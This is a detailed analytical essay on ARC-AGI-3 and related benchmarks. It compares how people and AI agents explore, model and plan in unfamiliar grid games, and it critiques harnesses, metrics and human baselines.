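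Several of these conditions could make models look worse than they are, and losing their reasoning certainly did. OpenAI estimates from the official recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, within the 42% to 51% range that the published solve rates suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 35 points below that estimate in the official harness and 10 points below it with better memory. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the model was run rather than from a lack of ability, although a real gap remained.

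It is less clear how much the same problem affected the March 2026 models. Opus 4.6's result on TR87 shows that it could do far more than its official score suggested, at least with a tool for running code. It may have failed on BP35 because it lacked the ability, or because of a difficulty that this harness didn't address. Running the March models through the Provider Adapter would show how much of their failure came from forgetting.

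Text input may also handicap models, because they have to pick out objects from rows of symbols. Tufa Labs' progress with images suggests that seeing the board helped its small model. But Astra reached 99.9% in the official test, so text can't be a serious obstacle for the strongest models.

Limits on spending can also lower a score. The test of Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's usual limit of $10,000, and the foundation responded by planning a strict maximum cost per game. It later spent almost $50,000 on a single run of Astra. If a game ends because the money runs out, the model may still have been making progress, so its score would partly reflect its price.

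Other differences could exaggerate the models' ability compared with people's. An agent can think for as long as its budget allows and consult its notes or earlier reasoning, while a participant has at most half an hour and can't write anything down. A person who fails under those conditions might still have been able to learn the rules.

Previous experience is the hardest difference between people and models to measure. Participants may have played many video games. A model starts each game without notes from the last one, but its training may have included thousands of similar games. The semi-private games were new to Astra, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. But a person who learns a game in eight minutes and a model that learns it as quickly after training on many imitations would have needed very different amounts of experience. The action count doesn't capture that difference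 because it starts when the game begins.

These differences now matter less for judging whether the best models can match ordinary people at these games. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, on harder games than those on which the average tester scored an estimated 48%. Its lead is much larger with the Provider Adapter. Letting people use paper and paying them to use fewer actions might narrow that lead. But they would have to improve a great deal to catch up, since Astra used about half as many actions as the median person who finished a level, and many participants never finished.

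## What the tests show about exploration

The number of actions an agent takes on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well it explores. In its review of the 2025 trial, ARC Prize distinguished exploration (actions taken to learn how a game works) from execution (actions taken to carry out a plan). But a recording of a game doesn't show which actions are which. A player in LS20 who walks up to the black box may be trying to finish the level, checking whether the box opens, or both. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that someone who keeps pushing the same object could be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief.

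*ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration as one of four abilities, along with modelling the game, setting goals, and planning and execution. It measures all four with one count of actions, so an agent that explores badly and plans well can get the same score as one that does the opposite. The abilities also depend on each other. *OPINE-World* treats exploration as a capability of the whole system, because an agent needs a planner to reach informative states efficiently and has to check its theories against what it has already seen. An agent that picks a useful object to test but can't plan a route to it will still explore badly.

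### Exploring before there is a goal

AutumnBench gets around part of this problem by letting players explore before they have anything to achieve. Warrier and colleagues call the method WorldTest. In its first phase, the player interacts with a small grid world that gives no score or reward. The player can use the arrow keys, click on cells, wait for one time step or reset the world to its starting state, and decides when to stop. In the second phase, the player gets an explicit task in a modified version of that world. They write the step from one phase to the other as:

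τ: (M, ξ) ↦ (M′, R, H)

M is the world the player explored, and ξ is the particular question, such as which cells to hide. The function τ turns these into a modified world M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. Players know the type of test before they explore, but not ξ, so they can't simply look for the one fact they will need. There are three types of test:

- In **masked-frame prediction**, the player watches a recording with parts of the picture hidden, then chooses from six options what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame.
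- In **change detection**, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to report when. The right time step earns full marks, a later one earns partial credit and an earlier one earns nothing.
- In **planning**, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

Different kinds of exploration help with different tests. Suppose plants in one of these worlds grow by themselves. A player who has only clicked on things may know how to plant a seed, but one who has also waited will know how fast it grows and can notice if that changes.

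The test scores still combine exploration with other abilities, since a player may explore well and then plan badly. Warrier and colleagues therefore also measured what share of each world's conditional rules players triggered at least once during exploration. The average was 92.5% for people and between 69.3% and 82.5% for the five 2025 models in their main study. Each model tended to score better in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.40, so the share of rules triggered accounts for at most about 16% of the variation in a model's scores. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of the five, 27.5%, although it had triggered fewer rules than Claude 4 Sonnet. Many of the models' failures must have come after they had seen the relevant rule take effect.

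### Resets and waiting

The 2025 models rarely waited or reset, though these are two of the most informative actions. Waiting shows what a world does by itself, and resetting lets a player repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Warrier and colleagues counted the distinct actions that players used. Resetting and waiting each made up 12.5% of these for people, but less than 7% combined for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest combined share, 2.1%, and never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, while people reset at least once in every world.

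Warrier and colleagues also compared what players did just before and after a reset. For each reset, they found the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order on both sides, allowing gaps, and expressed its length as a ratio between 0 and 1. If a player made ten moves before a reset and ten after, and six matched in order, the ratio would be 0.6. The average was 0.637 for people, and among the models it ranged from 0.188 for o3 to 0.360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers interpret people's higher average as a sign that they were running controlled experiments.

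That is plausible, but the interface may have exaggerated the difference. People's worlds kept running at three to eight frames per second, and every idle frame counted as a wait, so someone who stopped to think for two seconds would have "waited" between 6 and 16 times. The models waited only when they selected that action. Because the comparison around resets included waits, two pauses for thought could look like a repeated experiment. Repeating the analysis without the automatic waits would show how much of the difference remains. Automatic waits don't affect the figures on resets alone, which still show a large gap between people and Claude 4 Sonnet but a much smaller one between people and o3, which skipped resets in only three worlds.

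People also adapted better to each world's controls, clicking on many different cells in some worlds and hardly any in others. In YS322, they clicked on an average of 75.7 different cells, while the models' averages ranged from 7.0 to 23.3. In XHGKQ, people averaged only one cell, while the models averaged between 2.0 and 11.3. The paper states that people clicked on more cells than the models in every world, but its table contradicts this.

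These findings are now mainly of historical interest. When Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on AutumnBench, it scored 39.9%, compared with 90.2% for the 80th-percentile human baseline. Its best score was 55.8% on planning, and its worst was 19.8% on change detection. Opus 4.6 predates the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so its AutumnBench result is a poor guide to models that now finish every game.

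### Newer models choosing their own experiments

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to newer models. Its two artificial worlds are a small programming language called AlienCode and a formal proof system called AlienLogic. Each comes with a manual of ordinary rules, many of which don't hold in that world. For example, AlienCode has a hidden rule that alters every whole number in a program, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. An agent that relies on the manual or on its general knowledge of programming will get most tasks wrong.

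The agent explores for four rounds by writing programs or proofs and observing the results. After each round, it must solve 70 new tasks without running anything. In AlienCode, Claude Opus 5 improved from 3.8% to 89.0% in its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.0% to 88.1%. When models had the same number of turns to think but got no results from the world, none scored above 11.0%. Their improvement therefore came from experiments, which is strong evidence that models from 2026 can learn unfamiliar rules by exploring.

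GPT-5.6 Sol found two errors in the manual with one well-chosen experiment. It made a short list and asked for the items at several positions, along with several slices of the list. Every answer differed from what the manual predicted, and the pattern showed that two of the manual's rules for counting positions were wrong. Those rules matter in 51 of the 70 tasks. By the end of that round, the model's score had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%.

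*ExplorationBench* also concludes that exploration works best when the model designs its own experiments. To test this, the researchers made each model repeat the experiments from its own best run, so it saw the same evidence but didn't choose what to try next. In AlienCode, the median score was 67.4% when models chose for themselves and 41.2% when they repeated earlier experiments.

Most of that difference may be due to luck. The 67.4% comes from the best of each model's three runs, while the replay was a single run. If we use each model's average instead, the median is 43.0%, almost the same as with the replay. Choosing experiments may still help somewhat, because the replayed ones came from an unusually successful run and we might expect them to produce better results than average. In AlienLogic, replaying the experiments worked as well as choosing them.

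The quality of the experiments affects scores. With a fixed list of randomly generated programs, the median score in AlienCode was only 5.7%. In AlienLogic, random proofs led to scores a median of 22.1 points lower than replayed proofs did.

The models' scores also varied widely between runs. Kimi K3's three runs in AlienCode had final scores from 5.7% to 79.0%, although every run in that world used nearly all of the 48 experiments allowed. *ExplorationBench* didn't test people, so it can't show whether they would be more consistent.

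### What players say they are doing

Another way to separate exploration from execution is to ask players to explain their actions as they go. For a 2026 study of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Liu and colleagues recruited people online, who first had to win a practice game within ten minutes while talking into a microphone. The researchers then assigned each person three games, with up to an hour for each. They asked players to put detailed explanations ahead of speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence.

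The resulting dataset has 144 successful runs by 64 people and covers all 25 public games. It matches 136,876 actions with what the players were saying at the time. The researchers also collected 250 published runs by AI agents on the same games. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the purpose of each stretch of play, based on the players' speech or the agents' written reasoning and on what was happening in the game.

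People used 47.2% of their actions to pursue a goal, 9.1% to gather information and 28.4% to do both. In the agents' successful runs, the shares were 57.1%, 11.9% and 30.5%. About three quarters of people's information-seeking actions also served a goal, so counting only actions with no other purpose as exploration would miss most of it. In the game CN04, for instance, one player tried to connect two shapes while saying they would "try and see what happens." The attempt could have solved part of the level, and it also showed which connections worked.

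The three percentages add up to 84.7% for people and 99.5% for agents, probably because people didn't always say enough to reveal why they were doing something. Among actions with one of these purposes, the share aimed at getting information was nearly the same for people (44%) and agents (43%).

The larger difference was in how they looked for information:

| Type of information-seeking | People | Agents |
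|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Several of these at once | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Unclear | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In LF52, one player explored without a hypothesis. They said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, and clicked on them to find out. In SC25, a player tested a guess that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport their character by drawing it and checking where the character ended up. Later, when the character arrived somewhere unexpected, the player tried other patterns and came to suspect that the character's size mattered.

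The table doesn't establish that people are more willing than agents to try things just to see what happens, because more than a third of the agents' information-seeking actions fell into the mixed category. If all of these included some exploration without a hypothesis, the agents' share would be 46.2%, higher than people's. An agent may write several reasons for a long series of moves, while a person usually mentions one thing at a time, so the labels may partly reflect how agents and people explain their actions.

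Other features of the study could affect the comparison. People who have to keep talking may say "let's see what this does" when they have a vague idea they haven't yet put into words. Agents often have the opposite incentive because some of their harnesses require them to state hypotheses. The human data include only successful runs, so they can't show whether people who failed explored differently. Liu and colleagues checked 30 of the purpose labels by hand and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be almost 10%.

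The same dataset includes a measure of exploration that doesn't depend on speech, the share of mechanisms that players triggered. People triggered 98.4% of the main mechanisms on the levels they reached, while agents triggered between 87.4% and 95.3%, depending on the agent. But agents triggered more of the mechanisms within the first five actions of a level, between 39.6% and 55.7% compared with 34.1% for people. Perhaps people took longer because they had been told not to hurry.

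### When players stop trying new things

A player who has found one way to make progress has to decide whether to look for a better one. ARC-AGI-3 offers little reason to keep looking, since a level ends as soon as the player solves it. In *Learn2Play Bench*, players return to the same game and can improve their score each round.

The hidden rules are new or deliberately contrary to common sense. In the office game *SynergyCorp*, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. A model that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly until it tries something that seems unwise. Half of the games stay the same from round to round. In the other half, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules don't, so players can't succeed just by repeating moves that worked earlier.

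*Poisoner* is one of the games that change. The player serves dishes to a king and learns about his tastes from what he accepts. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the first five rounds, although the king sometimes rejected it. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't matter. When he then accepted a dish that wasn't hot, it ruled out temperature too and tested saltiness next. By testing one property at a time, it could tell which one explained the king's choice.

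The benchmark measures how much players repeat themselves by comparing their actions in consecutive rounds:

similarity = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the numbers of actions in the two rounds, and M is the number that match in order. In the games that stay the same, the average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. When their score fell in one round, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

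*Learn2Play Bench* suggests that people explore more varied strategies, while agents tend to repeat what has worked. But the human figures come only from the three highest-scoring students in each game. The agents all used Claude Opus 5 with one of six methods for storing experience, and none of these performed as well as the same model in Claude Code. One method kept no memory between rounds, so the agent couldn't deliberately try something different from last time. The difference in recovery (13 of 39 cases for people, 52 of 238 for agents) could easily have arisen by chance.

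A player who has found the best route through an unchanging dungeon should repeat it. Repetition becomes a problem when the player stops looking for better options too early. This happened in *GemForge*, where players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After one combination failed, an agent using Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and settled on a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791. In another run, the software that summarised the agent's experience turned a single failure into a ban on many combinations the agent had never tried, and the agent scored 83 in each of the last three rounds.

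In both cases, the agent treated one failed experiment as a general rule. An agent that kept the original record could at least check how little evidence supported the rule. People also stop testing, as the two best human players of *Model Auditor* did.

### Levels solved by systematic trial

An agent can also explore without forming any theory of the game. The programs with the best early results on ARC-AGI-3 did little more than track what they had tried. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the 2025 contest ranked entries by the number of levels they completed in three private games. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%.

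StochasticGoose used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and favoured those actions. This is useful in a game where most of the 4,096 cells don't respond to clicks. But a change on the screen isn't necessarily progress, and the program had no information about the game's goal. ARC Prize reports that StochasticGoose used 255,964 actions, or about 14,200 for every level it completed.

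The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, completed 13 levels by building a map of the screens it had seen and avoiding actions that led in circles. When it finished a level, it worked backwards to estimate how far each earlier screen had been from the solution, and trained a small network on those estimates. An entry that used a language model finished only five levels but scored higher, 8.04% against Blind Squirrel's 6.71%, because the score rewarded using fewer actions.

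Rudakov and colleagues took systematic trial further with a program that does no learning at all. It works as follows:

1. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour and ignores what looks like a status bar. Otherwise, every change in the move counter would make the screen look new.
2. It records each different screen as a point on a map and each action as an arrow between two points.
3. It tries actions it hasn't yet tested on the current screen, starting with clicks on the patches that look most like buttons.
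4. If there are none left at that priority, it takes the shortest known route to a screen where there are.
5. Once it has tested all the promising actions it can reach, it moves on to less promising ones.

In eight-hour runs, this program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six early games. It doesn't need to guess the goal, because it will eventually find the winning action if it tries enough actions in enough situations. The method works when a level has few possible states and the same action always has the same effect.

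The program got stuck on LS20 from level 3, where the player has to change the key's colour as well as turn it. Each combination of the player's position and the key's shape, colour and orientation is a separate point on the map, so the number of points grows very quickly. A person who has discovered that a tile changes the key's colour doesn't need to test it again with the key in every orientation, but the program does, because it only records particular screens and has no general rule to apply.

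A completed level is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the game. Efficient play is better evidence, especially on later levels that combine rules from earlier ones. In an official test, an agent gets only 2,890 actions even on the long level 6 of DC22. StochasticGoose used far more than that per completed level. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, has since switched to a language model for its 2026 entry, The Duck, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls a "spiritual successor".

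Efficient completion doesn't prove that an agent has discovered everything about a game. In the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, GPT-6 Astra completed all 183 public levels with the Provider Adapter, but triggered only 287 of the 320 mechanisms they had listed as necessary. Their code may have failed to detect some of the other 33, or players may be able to win without them. If Astra bypassed them, its score shows that it learned enough to win quickly, which may be less than a person learns by exploring freely. AutumnBench's separate tests could reveal that difference, because they can cover parts of a world that a player didn't need to win.

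## What the tests show about modelling and planning

An agent that finishes a level in half as many actions as people take may have learned the rules faster, planned a shorter route or made fewer mistakes. Comparing runs of the same level helps to tell these explanations apart, as do players' notes, programs and recorded speech.

### Separating learning from execution

*ARC-AGI-3* records two action counts for each level besides the human baseline. The optimal run is the estimated minimum for someone who already understands the game, and the best first run is the fewest actions any participant took. The foundation treats the difference as the number of actions needed to explore the game and learn its mechanisms.

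Suppose the optimal run takes 20 actions, the best first run 26 and the baseline run 41. The gap between the baseline and the optimal run then has two parts:

baseline − optimal = (best first run − optimal) + (baseline − best first run)

21 = 6 + 15

By the foundation's measure, learning took six actions. Some of the other 15 were probably for learning too, since the median player likely explored more than the fastest one, but some may have come from a longer route or wrong key presses.

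Even the estimate of six actions for learning is uncertain. The fastest player may have guessed a rule correctly and so used no actions to learn it. If a solution shorter than the foundation's estimate exists, learning took more than six actions. Knowledge also carries over between levels, so someone who tests everything on level 1 looks slow there and quick on level 4. Many actions both explore and make progress, so they can't be divided exactly between the two.

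An experiment in *Schema* isolates planning more directly. On level 5 of LS20, the player has to meet a moving marker that turns the key, then reach the box before energy runs out. One agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, could search for a route with a program it had written to imitate the game, and it finished in 65 actions. Another agent used the same model but had no search tool. Its program reproduced all 252 moves it had made before reaching the level, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. Planning probably explains most of the difference. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the second agent's program may have fit the earlier levels but lacked something new on level 5.

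### Astra's notes

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation it invented during play. The examples come from S5I5, where the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured parts, and WA30, where the player carries things.

| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" | The level and how far a part has turned |
| "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" | A plan, as an ordered list of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10 |
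| "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" | Which cell to click for each operation |
| "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" | The time, and the player's position, load and direction |

Other models write similar notes, but ARC Prize considers Astra's unusually precise and dense. That matters in the Standard harness, where notes are a model's only record of its reasoning.

Good notes don't fully replace memory, though. Liu and colleagues found that in the Standard harness, Astra later abandoned or distorted 55 of the 221 main mechanisms it had correctly recognised (25%). With the Provider Adapter, it did so for 4 of 132 (3%). Some of that difference may come from the records, because the Provider Adapter hides Astra's reasoning and so leaves fewer statements that could show it abandoning or distorting a mechanism.

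### TU93 from observation to plan

TU93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Its nine levels have a combined human baseline of 462 actions.

A player starts with what is on the screen and may guess, as one think-aloud participant did, that a green spot is the exit and walk towards it. They then notice that other things in the maze move. One participant saw that an enemy followed the path they had taken and planned to lead it on a detour. The participant didn't work out how far behind the enemy would be, but knowing roughly how it moved was enough to suggest a plan.

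Agents often write such rules more exactly. One agent using the OPINE-World harness recorded a patrol's route as rows 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40, with a round trip of eight valid moves. The patrol takes four moves to reach the far end and four to return, so if it starts on row 16, it will be on row 34 after 3 and 5 moves, and again after 11 and 13. A player who has to cross its route at row 34 can plan to arrive on a different move.

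ARC Prize also ran Astra on TU93 in PRO-LONG, the harness by Alexis Fox and colleagues that lets a model use code to search a complete record of its game. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py to find routes. It then added combat_solver.py, with rules for fighting, and patrol_solver.py, with rules for patrols that move. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared predictions with what happened on the screen.

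Agents using the Schema harness finished all nine levels of TU93 in 195 to 255 actions, depending on the model, which is about half the human baseline. But these agents can try many routes inside their own programs, and these trials do not count as actions. On level 3 of LS20, one search examined 2,496 positions to find a 15-step route. Participants in San Francisco had to search mentally or by moving the piece.

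### Schema, OPINE-World and VISTA

The three harnesses differ mainly in how they store what an agent has learned. With Schema, the agent writes a program P that predicts what each action will do:

(predicted screen, new internal state) = P(internal state, current screen, action)

The internal state holds information that the current screen doesn't show. The agent then works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises the program to express its current theory of the game.
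2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The agent chooses a target, such as finishing the level or testing a doubtful rule, and the harness searches the program for a route to it.
4. The harness carries out the route one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

In LS20, one version of the program predicted that the key would stay orange after the player stepped on a certain tile, but the key turned blue. That version accounted for 138 of the 139 recorded moves. After the agent added the missing rule, the program accounted for all 139.

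With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, which also lets it write programs and keep notes. To find out what made the difference, the researchers removed one part of Schema at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
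| No route search | 59.2% |
| Notes in ordinary language instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking of predictions while acting | 52.4% |

In one run on level 2 of LS20, an agent planned 43 actions on the assumption that it could refuel at the same tile twice. After the first action, a step off the tile, the tile was gone. The agent did not check this result against its plan, so it carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

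OPINE-World also has the agent write a program and checks it by replaying past moves, but keeps uncertain ideas in ordinary language until there is enough evidence to program them. In FT09, where clicking a tile changes its colour and sometimes its neighbours' colours, the agent can note that a neighbour's position may matter before it knows how.

*OPINE-World* adds a statistical record of what happened each time the agent took an action on a type of object in a given context. The harness uses it to suggest what to test next:

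priority = 1 − (number of times the most common result occurred) / (1 + number of trials)

If five clicks on a type of tile all turned it red, the priority is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. If three clicks turned it red and two turned it blue, the priority is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. In a game without chance, mixed results mean the agent has overlooked something that affects the outcome.

Removing this record lowered Opus 4.8's score from 78.4% to 58.2% and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. The paper attributes the loss to weaker exploration. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full version observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one only 449. But the full version also completed 60 levels in those games, compared with 27, and later levels contain new things to observe. The reduced version saw slightly more effects per completed level (16.6 against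 15.3), so the number of effects doesn't establish how the record helped. Better evidence is that repeated sequences made up 14.4% of the reduced version's actions, compared with 6.0% of the full version's.

In VISTA, the model predicts what an action will do by reasoning in words, without needing a program that simulates the game. VISTA stores every screen as an image, including those within animations, and lets the model call up old screens, enlarge parts of them and read exact colours. The model keeps one file of lasting knowledge about the game and another for its current situation.

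This worked about as well as writing programs. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99%. *VISTA* reports tests of individual parts with GPT-5.6 Sol. A version with continuous memory and notes scored 70.05%, and adding the stored images and the tools for inspecting them raised this to 94.10%. An agent can therefore play these games efficiently without an executable model, as long as it can go back and check what happened.

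*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further and argues that perception, rather than planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. One VISTA test seems to support this. Replacing the rows of numbers in the official harness with pictures raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 47.32%. But in the complete VISTA harness, rows of numbers worked about as well as pictures. A board takes roughly 4,000 tokens as numbers and 308 as a picture, so part of the first improvement may have come from fitting more of the game into the model's memory. Schema's score also dropped without route search, which shows that planning matters.

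### What people and agents understood

Liu and colleagues searched successful runs for qualitative descriptions, which explain roughly how a mechanism works without giving every condition, time or distance. Half of the 144 human runs contained at least one, compared with 14.3% of the 119 runs by agents using these three harnesses. In G50T, for example, one person said only that a grey clone was following them, while an agent recorded a downward movement of exactly six pixels.

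People may well think in rougher terms than agents, but the records make any difference look larger than it is. An agent has to include distances for its program to work, whereas a person talking while playing has no reason to say "six pixels", even if they could judge the distance well.

People also recognised mechanisms later than agents with harnesses did. On average, people first correctly recognised a mechanism 90.8 actions after it first took effect, and agents did so after 24.4. Once they had recognised all the main mechanisms of a level, people needed another 95.1 actions on average to complete it, and agents needed 49.2. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that people used more actions than agents both to learn the mechanisms and to complete the level afterwards.

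The second comparison covers only levels where the records show that the player had recognised every main mechanism introduced so far. This was true of 228 of the 1,057 levels people completed and one of 183 levels for Astra with the Provider Adapter, although Astra completed every game. The qualifying levels may also differ in length between people and agents, and people had no reason to hurry. Comparing people and agents on the same levels would remove the difference in length.

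The table shows how often players made mistakes and later corrected them.

| | People: mistakes | People: corrected | Agents: mistakes | Agents: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a mechanism | 15 | 11 (73%) | 593 | 451 (76%) |
| Plan that failed | 1,002 | 916 (91%) | 822 | 728 (89%) |
| Action different from the intended one | 136 | 134 (99%) | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Agents had about five recorded false beliefs per run, while people had about one in every ten runs. People were probably wrong more often than that. As with early recognitions, agents' notes and code gave the researchers more beliefs to check.

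Failed plans are easier to see because the player tries something and it doesn't work. People and agents had almost the same number, about seven per run. People made far more slips, such as clicking just outside a button, and this difference is probably real, since an agent sends exact coordinates. The high correction rates are weak evidence of how well people or agents recover in general, because the comparison includes only successful runs.

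When they didn't know a level's goal, agents named at least one possible goal in 79 of 83 cases, and people did so in 36 of 57. Again, agents may have had more ideas or may only have written more of them down.

### What a high score supports

A score near 100% is direct evidence only of skill at learning unfamiliar grid games. ARC Prize argues more broadly in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, the same demands agents face in real-world tasks. But when Astra passed the human baseline, ARC Prize said this didn't make it a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

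Several of these limits make the agents' methods work better than they would elsewhere. Schema and OPINE-World both treat a single wrong prediction as a sign that the program needs repair. Suppose a door opens at random 80% of the time. A program that always predicts it will open has about a 1% chance of matching all 20 recorded attempts (0.8²⁰). OPINE-World would also treat the mixed results as evidence of a hidden cause and keep looking for one. According to its paper, games with chance would require major changes.

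ARC-AGI-3 includes hidden states and delayed effects, but usually in mild forms. LS20 hides part of a level in fog, and in G50T a clone repeats the player's earlier moves. The player can restart a level and face exactly the same situation, which makes it much easier to find out what caused what. A manager who changes a shop's prices can't rerun the month at the old prices to compare the results.

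The goal is also fixed, though it is hidden, and the game signals when the player has reached it. Many levels require intermediate steps, such as turning a key before walking to a box, so players have to set subgoals. But they never have to decide what is worth achieving or when a result is good enough.

The best available evidence on whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance on other tasks comes from other games. *Schema* lists results on MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. Seven models have both an official ARC-AGI-3 score and a MazeBench score obtained with programming tools, and their rankings on the two are similar (rank correlation 0.90). However, seven models is a very small sample, and newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests might agree this well.

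MazeBench also shows the limits of a near-perfect score. Astra's ability to learn a short game in few actions evidently wasn't enough to master a maze that takes people days. Astra collected 23% of the gems, while the median among the 50 best human players, who spent an average of 37 hours in the maze, was 29%. With Schema, Astra collected 33 gems, more than those players' median.

VISTA also worked well on some other games. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the median person on AI GameStore's ten public games, which models in early 2026 were far from doing. But it got only 63.2% right on 39 picture puzzles that involve following a path or a line. The researchers also warn that the public games may have been in the models' training data.

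Some evidence indicates that scores can rise faster than general ability. Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that independent tests suggest narrower gains. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump, but The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible explanations.

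These results don't show whether a model with a higher ARC-AGI-3 score will do better at office or laboratory work. To find out, researchers could test many models on such work and check whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict the results better than release dates and programming scores do.

### Harder games that people can still solve

Since agents now complete the public games efficiently, Liu and colleagues propose several ways to make future games harder. They don't test whether untrained people could solve the harder games, which would depend a good deal on which proposal is used.

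Besides rules that defy common sense, they suggest emergent mechanisms, where the designer would program only how individual parts behave and players would discover what the parts can do together. Ten kinds of part can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so people couldn't try them all in 20 minutes. But people could probably still solve such a game if they could guess from the parts' shapes which ones fit together, or if a half-finished combination visibly did something useful.

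Random outcomes would be harder to combine with a human baseline. People can learn that a lever usually works, but they need repeated trials, and a lucky player will need fewer actions than an equally able unlucky one. The ARC Prize Foundation has already had to change its baseline, partly because players made lucky choices even in games without randomness. If outcomes were random, ten people per game would be far too few for a reliable action count.

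Hidden states and delayed effects might give agents an advantage. When an effect comes ten moves after its cause, the player has to remember those moves and work out which one caused it. An agent using VISTA can look up every earlier screen, while the people in San Francisco couldn't take notes. Most people should still manage short delays with a visible clue, such as a fuse burning down. Longer delays would be fairer if people could also review a recording of their game.

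Another proposal is to make the world too complex to model exactly, so that players have to rely on rough descriptions. This seems the most likely to keep games accessible, because people already describe mechanisms that way and a player can avoid a crowd without predicting every person's steps. Such games may not stay difficult for agents for long, though, since VISTA's success shows that agents don't need an exact program either.

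Liu and colleagues also suggest longer projects, such as building a machine that sorts and transports objects. The player would have to decide which parts to build, assemble them and fix whatever went wrong. Untrained people can do this, but probably not within the current time limit. Many participants also abandoned shorter games, so a longer one would need longer sessions and better rewards for persistence, or it would measure patience as much as planning.

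ARC Prize is also considering how to test open-ended innovation. Anyone could play a game in which players choose their own goals, but it would have no winning state, so neither the two-person rule nor the action count would work. Judges would have to compare what people and agents made without knowing who made what, so the human baseline would depend on the judges' taste as well as the players' ability.
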